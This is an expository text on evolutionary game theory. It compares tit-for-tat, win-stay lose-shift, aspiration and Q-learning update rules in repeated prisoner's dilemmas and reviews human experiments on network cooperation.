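Inertia makes a player slow to change strategy, whether its payoffs are good or bad. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player changes strategy only after a bad payoff and doesn't need to know what anyone else earned.

### One mistake in a repeated game

The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat won his first tournament, which had 14 entries, and then a second with 63, although the second group knew the results of the first.

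*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the first tournament and found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and how the winner was chosen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication some twenty years later. In another tournament, where each move had a 10% chance of being altered, it came sixth out of twenty-one.

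Mistakes are a particular problem for tit-for-tat. Win-stay, lose-shift handles them better. In the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a player using it counts payoffs of 3 and 2 as wins and 0 and −1 as losses. The table shows what happens if Ann and Ben follow the same strategy and Ann defects by mistake in round 2 (C means cooperate and D means defect).

| Round | Tit-for-tat: Ann | Tit-for-tat: Ben | Win-stay, lose-shift: Ann | Win-stay, lose-shift: Ben |
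|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | D (mistake) | C | D (mistake) | C |
| 3 | C | D | D | D |
| 4 | D | C | C | C |
| 5 | C | D | C | C |

Under tit-for-tat, Ben copies Ann's defection in round 3 while Ann copies Ben's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 1 per round instead of 2. Only another mistake can end this, and it is as likely to lead to steady mutual defection as to cooperation. Over a very long game, the two players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, so the average is still 1, however rare mistakes are.

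Under win-stay, lose-shift, Ann gets 3 in round 2 and defects again, while Ben gets −1 and switches to defection. Both get 0 in round 3, so both switch back to cooperation in round 4. Ann earns 3 over rounds 2 and 3, compared with 4 if she had cooperated, so she would not have gained by defecting on purpose either.

This recovery depends on the players moving at the same time. When they take turns, win-stay, lose-shift does not correct mistakes (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007, *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*).

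### Constant defectors

Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a partner who always defects. It cooperates and gets −1, then switches to defection and gets 0. Because 0 also counts as a loss, it switches back to cooperation. It cooperates every other round and averages −c/2, or −0.5, per round. Tit-for-tat cooperates with a constant defector only in the first round.

Constant defectors can still fail to invade a population that plays win-stay, lose-shift. While they are rare, nearly all their partners follow that strategy, so they receive b in every second round and average b/2. The residents nearly always meet each other and average b − c. Ignoring mistakes, defectors therefore earn less than the residents if

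b − c > b/2, which simplifies to b > 2c.

With a benefit of 3, defectors average 1.5 and residents 2. If the benefit were only 1.8, defectors would average 0.9 and residents 0.8, so defection would spread.

This calculation assumes a very long game. If another round follows with probability δ, the condition becomes δ ≥ c/(b − c). The threshold here is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for grim trigger. Win-stay, lose-shift needs a longer game because it punishes a defection for only one round at a time.

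The next table gives average payoffs per round in a very long game with rare mistakes, calculated with formulas from Imhof and colleagues. Each row shows what one strategy earns against each of the four strategies.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
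| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

In a population of tit-for-tat players, who earn 1, unconditional cooperators earn 2 because they never retaliate and so never start a feud. They spread, and once they are common, constant defectors can exploit them.

Unconditional cooperators cannot invade win-stay, lose-shift in this way. If a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, the defection earns 3, so the player keeps defecting until the next mistake. The unconditional cooperator averages only 0.5. Unconditional cooperators therefore remain rare, and defectors have few easy players to exploit.

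A variant called generous tit-for-tat can also avoid feuds by forgiving some defections. If it forgives each one with probability q, a constant defector averages 3q per round, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if q is below 2/3.

### Which strategy takes over

Nowak and Sigmund's first simulations of this kind, in 1992, included only strategies that respond to the partner's last move, with some chance of error. Most runs ended in constant defection. But if the initial population included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat, that strategy survived in small numbers until the defectors had run out of players to exploit. It then spread until generous tit-for-tat replaced it.

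The following year, Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, let strategies respond to the player's own last move as well, which makes win-stay, lose-shift possible. They described each strategy by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone began by choosing at random, and a few players with a new random strategy entered every hundred generations. After ten million generations, 90% of the runs had reached steady cooperation, and in nearly 92% of those the prevailing strategy was close to win-stay, lose-shift.

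Simulations in which players made no mistakes gave a different result. In the early 1990s Bruce Linster ran the 26 simplest deterministic strategies against each other, and only grim trigger generally grew to more than half the population. It probably did well because nobody defected by accident. Two grim trigger players who make occasional mistakes soon end up defecting for good.

Imhof and colleagues replaced simulation with an exact calculation for the four strategies in the table. They assumed a large but finite population in which players rarely make mistakes and new strategies appear very rarely. The outcome depends on which strategies are available.

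| Strategies available | Strategy that prevails |
|---|---|
| Always defect, tit-for-tat | tit-for-tat |
| The same, plus always cooperate | always defect |
| Always defect, win-stay, lose-shift | win-stay, lose-shift if b > 3c and selection is weak enough |
| All four | win-stay, lose-shift if b > 2c, otherwise always defect |

The threshold of 3c arises because win-stay, lose-shift and constant defection form a stag hunt, in which each strategy is the better reply to itself. Weak selection then favors whichever earns more in an evenly mixed population. Win-stay, lose-shift averages [(b − c) − c/2]/2 and constant defection averages b/4, so win-stay, lose-shift earns more if b exceeds 3c. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, both earn 0.75.

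Adding tit-for-tat lowers the threshold, even though tit-for-tat itself never prevails. It can invade a population of defectors because it loses almost nothing to them and gains when two tit-for-tat players meet. Because tit-for-tat helps displace the defectors, win-stay, lose-shift only has to keep them out once it is established, which requires b to exceed 2c.

In a population of 10,000 with a cost of 1, constant defection prevailed 92% of the time when the benefit was 2, and win-stay, lose-shift prevailed 97% of the time when it was 2.5. But cooperation can prevail below the threshold if players have other strategies available. When Imhof and colleagues added a generous tit-for-tat that forgave one defection in ten, it prevailed 63% of the time even with a benefit of only 1.5.

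### Why no strategy is safe from every sequence of invaders

These results come from comparing a limited set of strategies. If any strategy can appear and nobody makes mistakes, every equilibrium in a long enough repeated game can be invaded by some sequence of other strategies. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain this through "indirect invasions", in which one new strategy makes it possible for another to invade.

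Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat in a donation game with a 3/4 chance of another round, so games last four rounds on average. A few constant defectors could not invade, because each would earn 3 in total, all in the first round, while the tit-for-tat players earn 8. But an unconditional cooperator behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player as long as nobody defects, and also earns 8, so unconditional cooperators can become common by luck.

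A defector earns 12 in total from an unconditional cooperator. If a share y of the population cooperates unconditionally, a rare defector earns an average of 12y + 3(1 − y), which is more than 8 when y is above 5/9. Defectors can then spread, and they can take over before tit-for-tat recovers if there are enough unconditional cooperators.

A population of constant defectors can return to cooperation in a similar way.

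1. A variant of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round drifts in. Among defectors, it always defects, so it earns the same as they do.
2. Another variant, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner, appears. Against a constant defector, it loses 1.75 on average.
3. When the second variant meets the first, it loses 1 in the first round, but both cooperate from the second round on, so it expects 5 in total. It can invade once the first variant makes up more than about 26% of the population.

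The general argument relies on what a strategy would do in situations that never arise. In a cooperative population, a newcomer may cooperate like everyone else but be unwilling to punish defectors, a difference that has no effect until defectors arrive. In a population that cooperates less than fully, a newcomer may be willing to reward extra cooperation that no one has tried yet. Selection cannot remove either newcomer, because each gets the same payoffs as the residents.

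García and van Veelen tested this in simulations with 512 and 1,024 players, where strategies could become arbitrarily complicated. The payoffs were those of the donation game above with 1 added to each. Populations repeatedly moved from defection to cooperation and back.

Mistakes weaken the argument because they occasionally cause each reply in a strategy to be used. A player who would not punish a defection then earns a different payoff from one who would. As Imhof and colleagues report, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1990 that win-stay, lose-shift can be evolutionarily stable among strategies of finite complexity if players make mistakes, whereas tit-for-tat is not.

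### Aspiration levels

Win-stay, lose-shift needs a standard for what counts as a win, and an aspiration level provides one. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* distinguishes a deterministic aspiration rule, under which dissatisfied players always switch, from a probabilistic one, under which the chance of switching depends on the gap between payoff and aspiration. A convenient formula for a player with payoff π and aspiration level A is

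1 / (1 + e^(−w(A − π))),

where w again measures how strongly players respond to payoffs. The table shows the result for two players in the donation game with an aspiration level of 1 and a w of 2.

| Outcome | Payoff | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Defects against a cooperator | 3 | 0.02 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 0.12 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.88 |
| Cooperates against a defector | −1 | 0.98 |

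An aspiration level of 1 lies between the payoffs of mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so players tend to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation and to switch after mutual defection. The probability that two cooperators both keep their action is 0.78, as is the probability that two defectors both change theirs. If the same two players keep meeting, each cooperates about 73% of the time in the long run. With a very large w, the rule becomes win-stay, lose-shift.

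This strategy works so well only when the same partners keep meeting. A defector who exploits someone is satisfied at first, but the partner soon defects too, and then both want to switch to cooperation. If players meet someone new every round, the exploited player defects against somebody else instead of the exploiter.

Suppose players in a large population meet at random, revise one at a time, and always switch when dissatisfied. The share of cooperators, x, then depends on the aspiration level as follows.

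| Aspiration level | Who switches | Share of cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | nobody | whatever it was at the start |
| Between −1 and 0 | exploited cooperators | 0% |
| Between 0 and 2 | exploited cooperators, and defectors who meet defectors | 50% |
| Between 2 and 3 | everyone except defectors who meet cooperators | 38% |
| Above 3 | everyone | 50% |

In the third row, a share x(1 − x) of players want to give up cooperation and a share (1 − x)² want to take it up. These shares are equal when x is 1/2. Cooperation survives because players who defect against each other become dissatisfied, even though defectors still earn more on average than cooperators. But if people are satisfied with a payoff of 0, defectors have no reason to change, and cooperation disappears.

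Dissatisfied players can also imitate a neighbour instead of simply switching, as in the spatial model by Liu and colleagues. In that model, intermediate aspiration levels could produce almost complete cooperation. At high levels, everyone was always dissatisfied, so the model behaved like ordinary imitation.

### Aspirations that adapt

People may come to expect what they usually get. A simple way to model this is to let a player's new aspiration level be

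(1 − h)A + hπ,

where h is the speed of adaptation. This could help defection, since players who defect against each other for long enough would come to regard 0 as normal.

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, prove that two players who stay after success and shift after failure can end up cooperating most of the time in the long run. In their model, the same two players meet repeatedly, and each switches actions only if their payoff falls short of their aspiration, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations follow the players' payoffs but are occasionally nudged up or down at random. The result holds if aspirations adapt slowly enough and the nudges are rare enough.

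A rough calculation suggests why the speed matters. Suppose two players with aspirations of 1 are defecting, and each dissatisfied player switches with probability 1/2. They need eight rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation, which satisfies both. If h is 0.01, eight rounds of mutual defection would lower their aspirations only to 0.92. If h is 0.5, three rounds would lower them to 0.125. Their payoffs would then fall so little short of their aspirations that they would rarely try anything else, and they may get used to defecting before they learn that cooperation earns more.

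If both players defect and expect 0, neither has a reason to change until a random nudge raises an aspiration. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) study a related process in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* and find that it can settle on outcomes that are not Pareto-inferior, but also on certain Nash equilibria. Mutual defection is one of these equilibria, because neither player gains by switching alone and neither is hurt if the other switches. Players can reach either kind of outcome from a sizeable range of initial aspirations, so a pair that starts out expecting little can remain stuck in mutual defection.

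Adaptive aspirations also produce less cooperation when partners change. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Vega-Redondo and Palomino, 1999) considers a large population whose members meet new partners every period and share one aspiration level, based for example on the average payoff. Cooperation is then only partial, as the title indicates.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that initial aspirations also affect outcomes on a grid. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, they took the model where dissatisfied players imitate a neighbour and let aspirations change in response to payoffs.

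### Why networks stop mattering

An imitator with an own-payoff weight θ of 1 ignores its neighbours' payoffs and never changes its strategy. An aspiration learner also ignores its neighbours' payoffs, but it does change its strategy. Aspiration learners don't get the advantage that a network gives imitators, who can learn from successful cooperators nearby.

The physicists Giulio Cimini and Angel Sánchez compared seven update rules in the same simulations. Each player had a probability of cooperating with all their neighbours, which the update rule changed over time. The networks included lattices, random networks, networks with hubs, and two real networks, one of email contacts and one of users of encryption software. For comparison, they also rewired a random network after every round to approximate a well-mixed population. In one version, the payoffs were half those in the donation game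 with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

| Type of rule | Result with these payoffs | Does the network matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Four rules that copy with regard to payoffs | from full defection to substantial cooperation | yes |
| Copying a random neighbour | about the initial level on average | no |
| Gradual best response | full defection | no |
| Reinforcement of satisfactory actions | 30–40% cooperation with a moderate, fixed aspiration level | no |

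Under the last rule, players become more likely to repeat an action when its payoff exceeds their aspiration level, and less likely when it falls short. The moderate aspiration level was halfway between the payoffs of mutual defection and mutual cooperation, which is 1 in the donation game used here. When the aspiration level was higher than the payoff of mutual cooperation, players cooperated about half the time. When aspirations adapted, they settled between the payoffs of mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and the network still had no effect.

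Cooperation neither disappears nor takes over because dissatisfied players tend to switch strategies. In the donation game, if a share x of a player's neighbours cooperate, a defector averages 3x per neighbour and a cooperator averages 3x − 1. With an aspiration level of 1, a defector is dissatisfied when fewer than a third of its neighbours cooperate, and a cooperator when fewer than two thirds do. When cooperation is between one third and two thirds, only cooperators are dissatisfied, so cooperation falls. If it falls well below a third, defectors start trying it again.

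Cimini and Sánchez concluded that networks have no effect under the rules they tested in which players ignore others' payoffs. But their players used a single probability of cooperating, whatever their neighbours had just done. Players who ignore others' payoffs but can respond to their neighbours' actions have more to learn, and the number of neighbours can then make a difference.

### Learning the value of each action

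Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. An aspiration rule is a simple form of it. In Q-learning, a richer form, a player also takes account of its situation and of later rewards. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, contrast reinforcement learning with imitation, in which players copy others who are doing well.

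A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries one at random. After each round, it replaces the estimate for the action it took with

(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ × (the best estimate in the new situation)].

The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest experience gets, and γ determines how much the player values future rewards. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and a player values cooperating at 18. The player cooperates, earns 2, and reaches a new situation where it values the best action at 20. Its new estimate for cooperating is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.9 × 20), or 18.2, so it now values cooperating slightly more.

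Two Q-learners can learn to cooperate by playing each other. Zheng and colleagues describe a study of a donation game with a benefit of 1.2 and a cost of 0.2, in which pairs cooperated most when they gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. They sustained cooperation with win-stay, lose-shift, although nobody had programmed them to use it. If they put too much weight on the latest round, or too little on future rewards, defection could prevail.

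*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) examines how many neighbours such players should have. The researchers placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid, and each player drew between 1 and 12 neighbours from those closest to it. A player's situation was the number of those neighbours who had just cooperated. After two million rounds, cooperation was highest with three neighbours. On networks with hubs, cooperation was highest among players with four neighbours.

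| Neighbours on the grid | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | defects except for occasional random trials |
| 2 | cooperates for about 8 rounds at a time and defects for about 20 |
| 3 | cooperates for about 6 rounds at a time and defects for about 15 |
| 12 | cooperates for a single round at a time, then goes back to defecting |

Ku and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between having enough information and being able to learn from it. A player with three neighbours has to learn eight values, one for each action in each of four situations. A player with twelve neighbours has to learn 26, and some of the situations rarely occur. Consistent with this, a higher learning rate increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods and reduced it in small ones.

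Q-learning players with many neighbours, known as hubs, almost always defected. By contrast, networks with hubs were especially good for cooperation in Santos and Pacheco's simulations, where players imitated successful neighbours. A Q-learning hub has too many situations to learn about, and its neighbours do not copy it when it succeeds.

The dilemma was mild, with a benefit eleven times the cost, but cooperation was modest even at its peak, and the average player still preferred to defect in every situation. When γ was 0.7 or less, there was almost no cooperation, regardless of the number of neighbours.

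The number of neighbours is also an imperfect measure of information. On the grid, if a player has one neighbour, the chance that this neighbour is also responding to it is only about one in four, so the player has little reason to build up a relationship. One-way links can't fully explain why cooperation peaked at a moderate number of neighbours, because it also did so on networks where all links are mutual. Having more neighbours also gives a player less influence over what each one earns and does, which makes cooperation harder to reward. To separate this from the effect of information, researchers would have to change how many neighbours a player can observe without changing how many it plays with.

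## How people update their strategies in experiments

To find out which update rules people follow, researchers place volunteers on a virtual network and let them play a social dilemma for money. Each round, players usually choose one action towards all their neighbours, as in the models, and then see what each neighbour did and earned. Nobody tells them how to update their strategies, so the researchers infer the rules from thousands of choices.

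### A test of imitate-the-best

For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) recruited 400 biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a four-by-four grid with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten the computer moved everyone to a random place after each round.

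Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator earned nothing. In units of ten cents, this is the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, with 1 added to every payoff.

The students with fixed neighbours made 5,760 decisions about whether to keep or change their action. At the start, 38% of decisions did not fit imitate-the-best, the rule in Nowak and May's simulations. That share fell each round by about 4% of its previous value, reaching roughly 15% by the end.

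Imitation failed to explain 38% of the students' first decisions. But with only two actions, a player who picks one at random will agree with an imitator half the time. Traulsen and colleagues therefore modelled the students as a mixture of imitation and random choice. In this model, the unexplained 38% is only half of the random decisions, so 76% of first decisions were random and 24% were imitation. Simulated players who followed this mixture cooperated about as often as the students did.

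Some students had no different choice to copy, because all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had. The table compares these students' behaviour with the predictions of three rules. The aspiration level lies between the payoffs of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

| Situation | Decisions | Switched | Imitation | Best response | Aspiration rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator among four cooperators | 45 | 28% | keep | switch | keep |
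| Defector among four defectors | 1,400 | 25% | keep | keep | switch |

None of the rules fits both rows. About a quarter of the students switched in each situation, although the figure for the first comes from only 45 decisions and has a standard error of seven percentage points. Models usually assume far less spontaneous switching than this.

When neighbours differed, payoffs did matter. Students were more likely to switch the more they had earned below the best-earning neighbour who had done the opposite. The fitted selection strength, w, was 1.2 per euro, or about 0.12 in the ten-cent units of the donation game. A student switched with a probability of about 0.65 if that neighbour had earned 50 cents more. Traulsen and colleagues consider this selection strong enough that results for weak selection may not always apply.

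Defectors were slower to change than cooperators. At equal payoffs, the fitted curves give a cooperator a 53% chance of switching and a defector a 31% chance. In the models of inertia, cooperation benefits when cooperators are slower to change than defectors.

Students cooperated no more with fixed neighbours than with random ones. Cooperation began at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with random ones, and declined at about the same rate in both. Traulsen and colleagues attribute this to the students' spontaneous switching between strategies, which breaks up clusters of cooperators before they can grow. When their simulations included as much random choice as the students showed, fixed and random neighbours gave almost identical results.

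In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data and found that the students updated in the same way whether or not their neighbours changed. They also found less evidence of imitation than the raw figures suggest. About 75% of all choices matched the best-earning neighbour's action, but that action was nearly always defection, so a student who defected for any reason looked like an imitator. When the researchers shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, matches were only slightly rarer, though the difference was statistically significant.

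### Larger networks

A grid of 16 players leaves little room for clusters. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) put 169 students in Madrid on a 13 by 13 grid, each with eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector got nothing. Nowak and May had used the same kind of borderline prisoner's dilemma. When Grujić's team simulated imitate-the-best on this grid, cooperation either died out or took over almost completely, depending on the starting pattern.

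The students began with slightly more than 50% cooperation and settled at about 20% after some 25 rounds. They then played 60 rounds with changing neighbours, and cooperation stayed at around 20%. In a final part with fixed neighbours, it started at 32% and fell to about 20% again. More than 70% of the students' choices with fixed neighbours matched the best-earning neighbour's action, but matches were about as frequent in shuffled data. In a questionnaire afterwards, no student reported copying the best-earning neighbour.

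Students' choices depended on what their neighbours had done and on their own last action. In the final part of the experiment, students who had just cooperated were more than 50% likely to do so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected rarely cooperated, and were slightly less likely to when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call such players moody conditional cooperators.

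Other students hardly responded to their neighbours. In the table, someone is "mostly" a defector or cooperator if they chose that action more than two thirds of the time, whatever their neighbours had done.

| Type of player | First part, fixed neighbours | Second part, changing neighbours | Third part, fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
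| Moody conditional cooperator | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

In the third part, all types earned about the same on average, so players had little reason to change type. A simulation in which everyone was a moody conditional cooperator roughly reproduced the experiment's level of cooperation, but earnings varied much less. Adding the stubborn players corrected this.

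Moody conditional cooperation may be a form of reciprocity, with players rewarding neighbours they will meet again. The Madrid students' behaviour supports this reading. When their neighbours changed, students who had just cooperated were less likely to cooperate again if they had seen more cooperators. But the German students behaved in the same moody way with changing neighbours as with fixed ones. The German students had no earlier experience of the game, whereas the Madrid students had just played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, so earlier learning may explain the difference.

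Santos and Pacheco's simulations suggested that cooperation would do much better on networks with hubs. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues tested this in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), with 1,229 people at schools in Aragon, Spain. They placed 625 on a grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network where each had 2 to 16 neighbours. The payoffs were in the same proportions as in the Madrid experiment.

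Cooperation fell from about 60% to 40% within a few rounds, and then slowly to about 30%, with almost no difference between the two networks. Players' next actions depended on their own and their neighbours' last actions, but the payoff differences they saw did not predict what they did next. People with many neighbours cooperated about as often as people with few, although the sample of highly connected people was too small to be sure.

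The Aragon experiment did not exactly test the mechanism in Santos and Pacheco's simulations, in which hubs attract imitators because their total earnings are high. Participants' screens showed each neighbour's earnings per contact, so a cooperating hub would not have stood out. Even if it had, people who respond to actions rather than earnings would not have copied it.

Gracia-Lázaro (2012) had predicted the result in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*. In those simulations, cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators behaved as people had in Madrid, and the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks and in a well-mixed population.

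### When fixed networks sustain cooperation

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that earlier experiments had mostly used payoffs for which theory did not predict cooperation. In large networks with death-birth updating, theory predicts cooperation only when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the number of neighbours each player has. Rand and colleagues tested payoffs above and below this threshold.

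In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds on rings of about eight people. Everyone had two neighbours, and the benefit of cooperating was six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high when the students kept their places on the ring, but declined when the computer reshuffled them every round.

In the second experiment, 1,163 people played 15 rounds online in groups of about 24. The benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours were each 2, 4 or 6, giving nine combinations. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game in the three combinations where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, but kept falling in the other six. Final cooperation was not significantly higher where the two numbers were equal than where the ratio was lower than the number of neighbours.

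Clusters also formed only above the threshold, where cooperators had noticeably more cooperating neighbours than defectors did. Defectors there no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. When Rand and colleagues shuffled the neighbours in the same three combinations, cooperation declined.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested the condition further. In their experiment, 144 people in Brussels played 50 rounds in groups of 16, where each player had four neighbours and the benefit was five times the cost. Based on the earlier results, they expected 45 to 60% cooperation. Cooperation began at 50% but dropped to about 30% within ten rounds, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. They concluded that the condition might need revising.

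But a benefit-to-cost ratio above the number of neighbours is enough only in a very large network. If players ignore their own payoffs when updating, the formula in the section on holding on to a strategy gives a threshold of k(N − 2)/(N − 2k) for N players with k neighbours each. With 16 players and four neighbours each, the ratio must exceed 7. The table applies the formula to the main experiments. The games in Madrid and Aragon were not donation games, so for these the table uses Rand and colleagues' generalised ratio, (T + R − S − P)/(T + P − R − S), instead of b/c.

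| Players | Players per network | Neighbours | Ratio | Threshold | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale students | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | steady |
| Online, highest ratio | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | levelled off* |
| German students | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | fell |
| Brussels players | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | fell to 30–40% |
| Madrid students | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | fell to about 20% |
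| Aragon, grid | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | fell to about 30% |

*Combined result for the three online treatments above the threshold.

The Brussels result is therefore consistent with the theory, but the Aragon grid result is not, because cooperation fell even though the ratio was well above the threshold. Rand and colleagues object that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once. A single run does leave room for chance, because the 625 players responded to one another and so were not independent observations.

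Even where the threshold predicts the outcome, people may not be imitating their neighbours. Fixed neighbours can also reciprocate, and reshuffling them prevents both clusters and reciprocity. Rand and colleagues point out that cooperation declined in other experiments with fixed neighbours, so repeated play alone cannot sustain it. But reciprocity should also work better with a larger benefit and fewer neighbours. A player who defects to punish one neighbour also harms all the others, which means one other person if the player has two neighbours and five if the player has six.

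Group size affects cooperation even without a network. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) studied repeated dilemmas in continuous time with different numbers of players. They kept the payoffs from full cooperation, full defection, lone cooperation and lone defection the same for every group size, so the minimum patience needed for a cooperative equilibrium did not change. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

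People have another way to respond to defectors if they can choose their partners. In Rand, Arbesman and Christakis's *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011), players dropped defectors and formed links with cooperators when they could change their links frequently. Cooperation stayed high under these conditions, but it failed when players could change their links only rarely. Jordan, Rand and colleagues suggest in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013) that a defector in a changing network may start to cooperate, even among defectors, to attract better partners. Selfishness still spread between neighbours in such networks, perhaps because cooperators were willing to retaliate.

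### What people copy

Most network experiments show players both their neighbours' actions and their neighbours' earnings, so it is hard to tell which the players respond to. Grujić and Lenaerts showed neighbours' earnings to 80 of their 144 players and hid them from the other 64. Overall cooperation did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the players who saw earnings reacted more strongly to them.

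According to their statistical model, a player who earned as much as their neighbours changed action about 29% of the time in both groups. If the neighbours were ahead by 10 points, the rate rose to 35% when earnings were hidden and 44% when they were visible. Hidden earnings could still have some effect because players knew the payoff table and saw some of the actions that produced them. The stronger reaction to visible earnings looks like imitation of success, though Grujić and Lenaerts note that it could also be an emotional response to doing worse than others.

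Players' own last action affected their next choice more than their neighbours' actions did. In another of the models, having just cooperated raised a player's chance of cooperating again by 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour raised it by 2.7 points, or about 11 points if all four cooperated.

This helps to explain why the arrangement of the network can be unimportant. If a share c of the players cooperate, the average player has 4c cooperating neighbours, however the cooperators are arranged. When earnings are hidden, the share who cooperate in the next round is therefore

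0.215 + 0.352c + 0.027 × 4c,

which equals c when c is about 40%. When earnings are visible, the first term is 0.038 lower, and c settles at about 33%. Clustering gives some players more cooperating neighbours and others fewer, and because the effects simply add up, the average stays the same. The calculation is only an approximation, since moody players respond differently to their neighbours after cooperating than after defecting.

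People also differ in what they want to know about others. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) had 200 people in Groningen play several games in groups of five. Before each choice, players could pay a small fee for up to four pieces of information. Most who paid asked for either what all four other members had just done, or what two of them had just done and earned.

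A month later, the researchers regrouped 160 of these people by the kind of information they had preferred. They formed 16 groups of people who had looked at what was common, 8 of people who had looked at success, and 8 mixed groups. Each group then played 20 rounds of a social dilemma in which random noise sometimes made cooperation look more profitable than defection.

The groups that looked at what was common cooperated significantly more than those that looked at success, and they earned more as a result. The mixed groups fell in between. In the first round, 36% of people who looked at what was common cooperated, compared with 35% of those who looked at success, so the difference did not arise because the people who looked at what was common were more cooperative to begin with.

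Players responded differently depending on which kind of information they bought. After seeing others' success, both cooperators and defectors were more likely to switch if the opposite action had earned more. After seeing only actions, cooperators were more likely to keep cooperating the more cooperators they saw, while 35% of defectors switched to cooperation however many cooperators they saw. Van den Berg and colleagues simulated simplified versions of these responses and found a similar gap in cooperation. The evidence that the information itself caused the gap is good but not conclusive, because the players had chosen what to look at and the success condition had only eight groups.

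Players bought information before only about 36% of their decisions. When they didn't, they cooperated 63% of the time after cooperating and 16% of the time after defecting. A player who always behaved like this would cooperate about 30% of the time in the long run, without copying anyone.

Some theories of cultural evolution assume that people copy the majority or prestigious individuals with little concern for their own payoffs. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* argues that such blind copying would eventually lose out to more sophisticated learning. Many participants in Groningen preferred to look at what was common, but they did not simply follow the majority. If they had, the defectors among them would have become more likely to cooperate as the number of cooperators rose, which did not happen.

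Contributions in public goods games may fall because conditional cooperators are disappointed in the others, as Dawes's hypothesis suggests. They may also fall because people misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn from their own payoffs that keeping their tokens earns them more. These explanations are hard to separate in experiments that show players both the others' contributions and their own payoffs.

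Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants in Switzerland. They found that learning from payoffs was the more important cause of the decline. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* cites a meta-analysis of 237 public goods games by Burton-Chellew and Stuart West, in which people learned to defect more quickly when it was easier to see that defection paid best.

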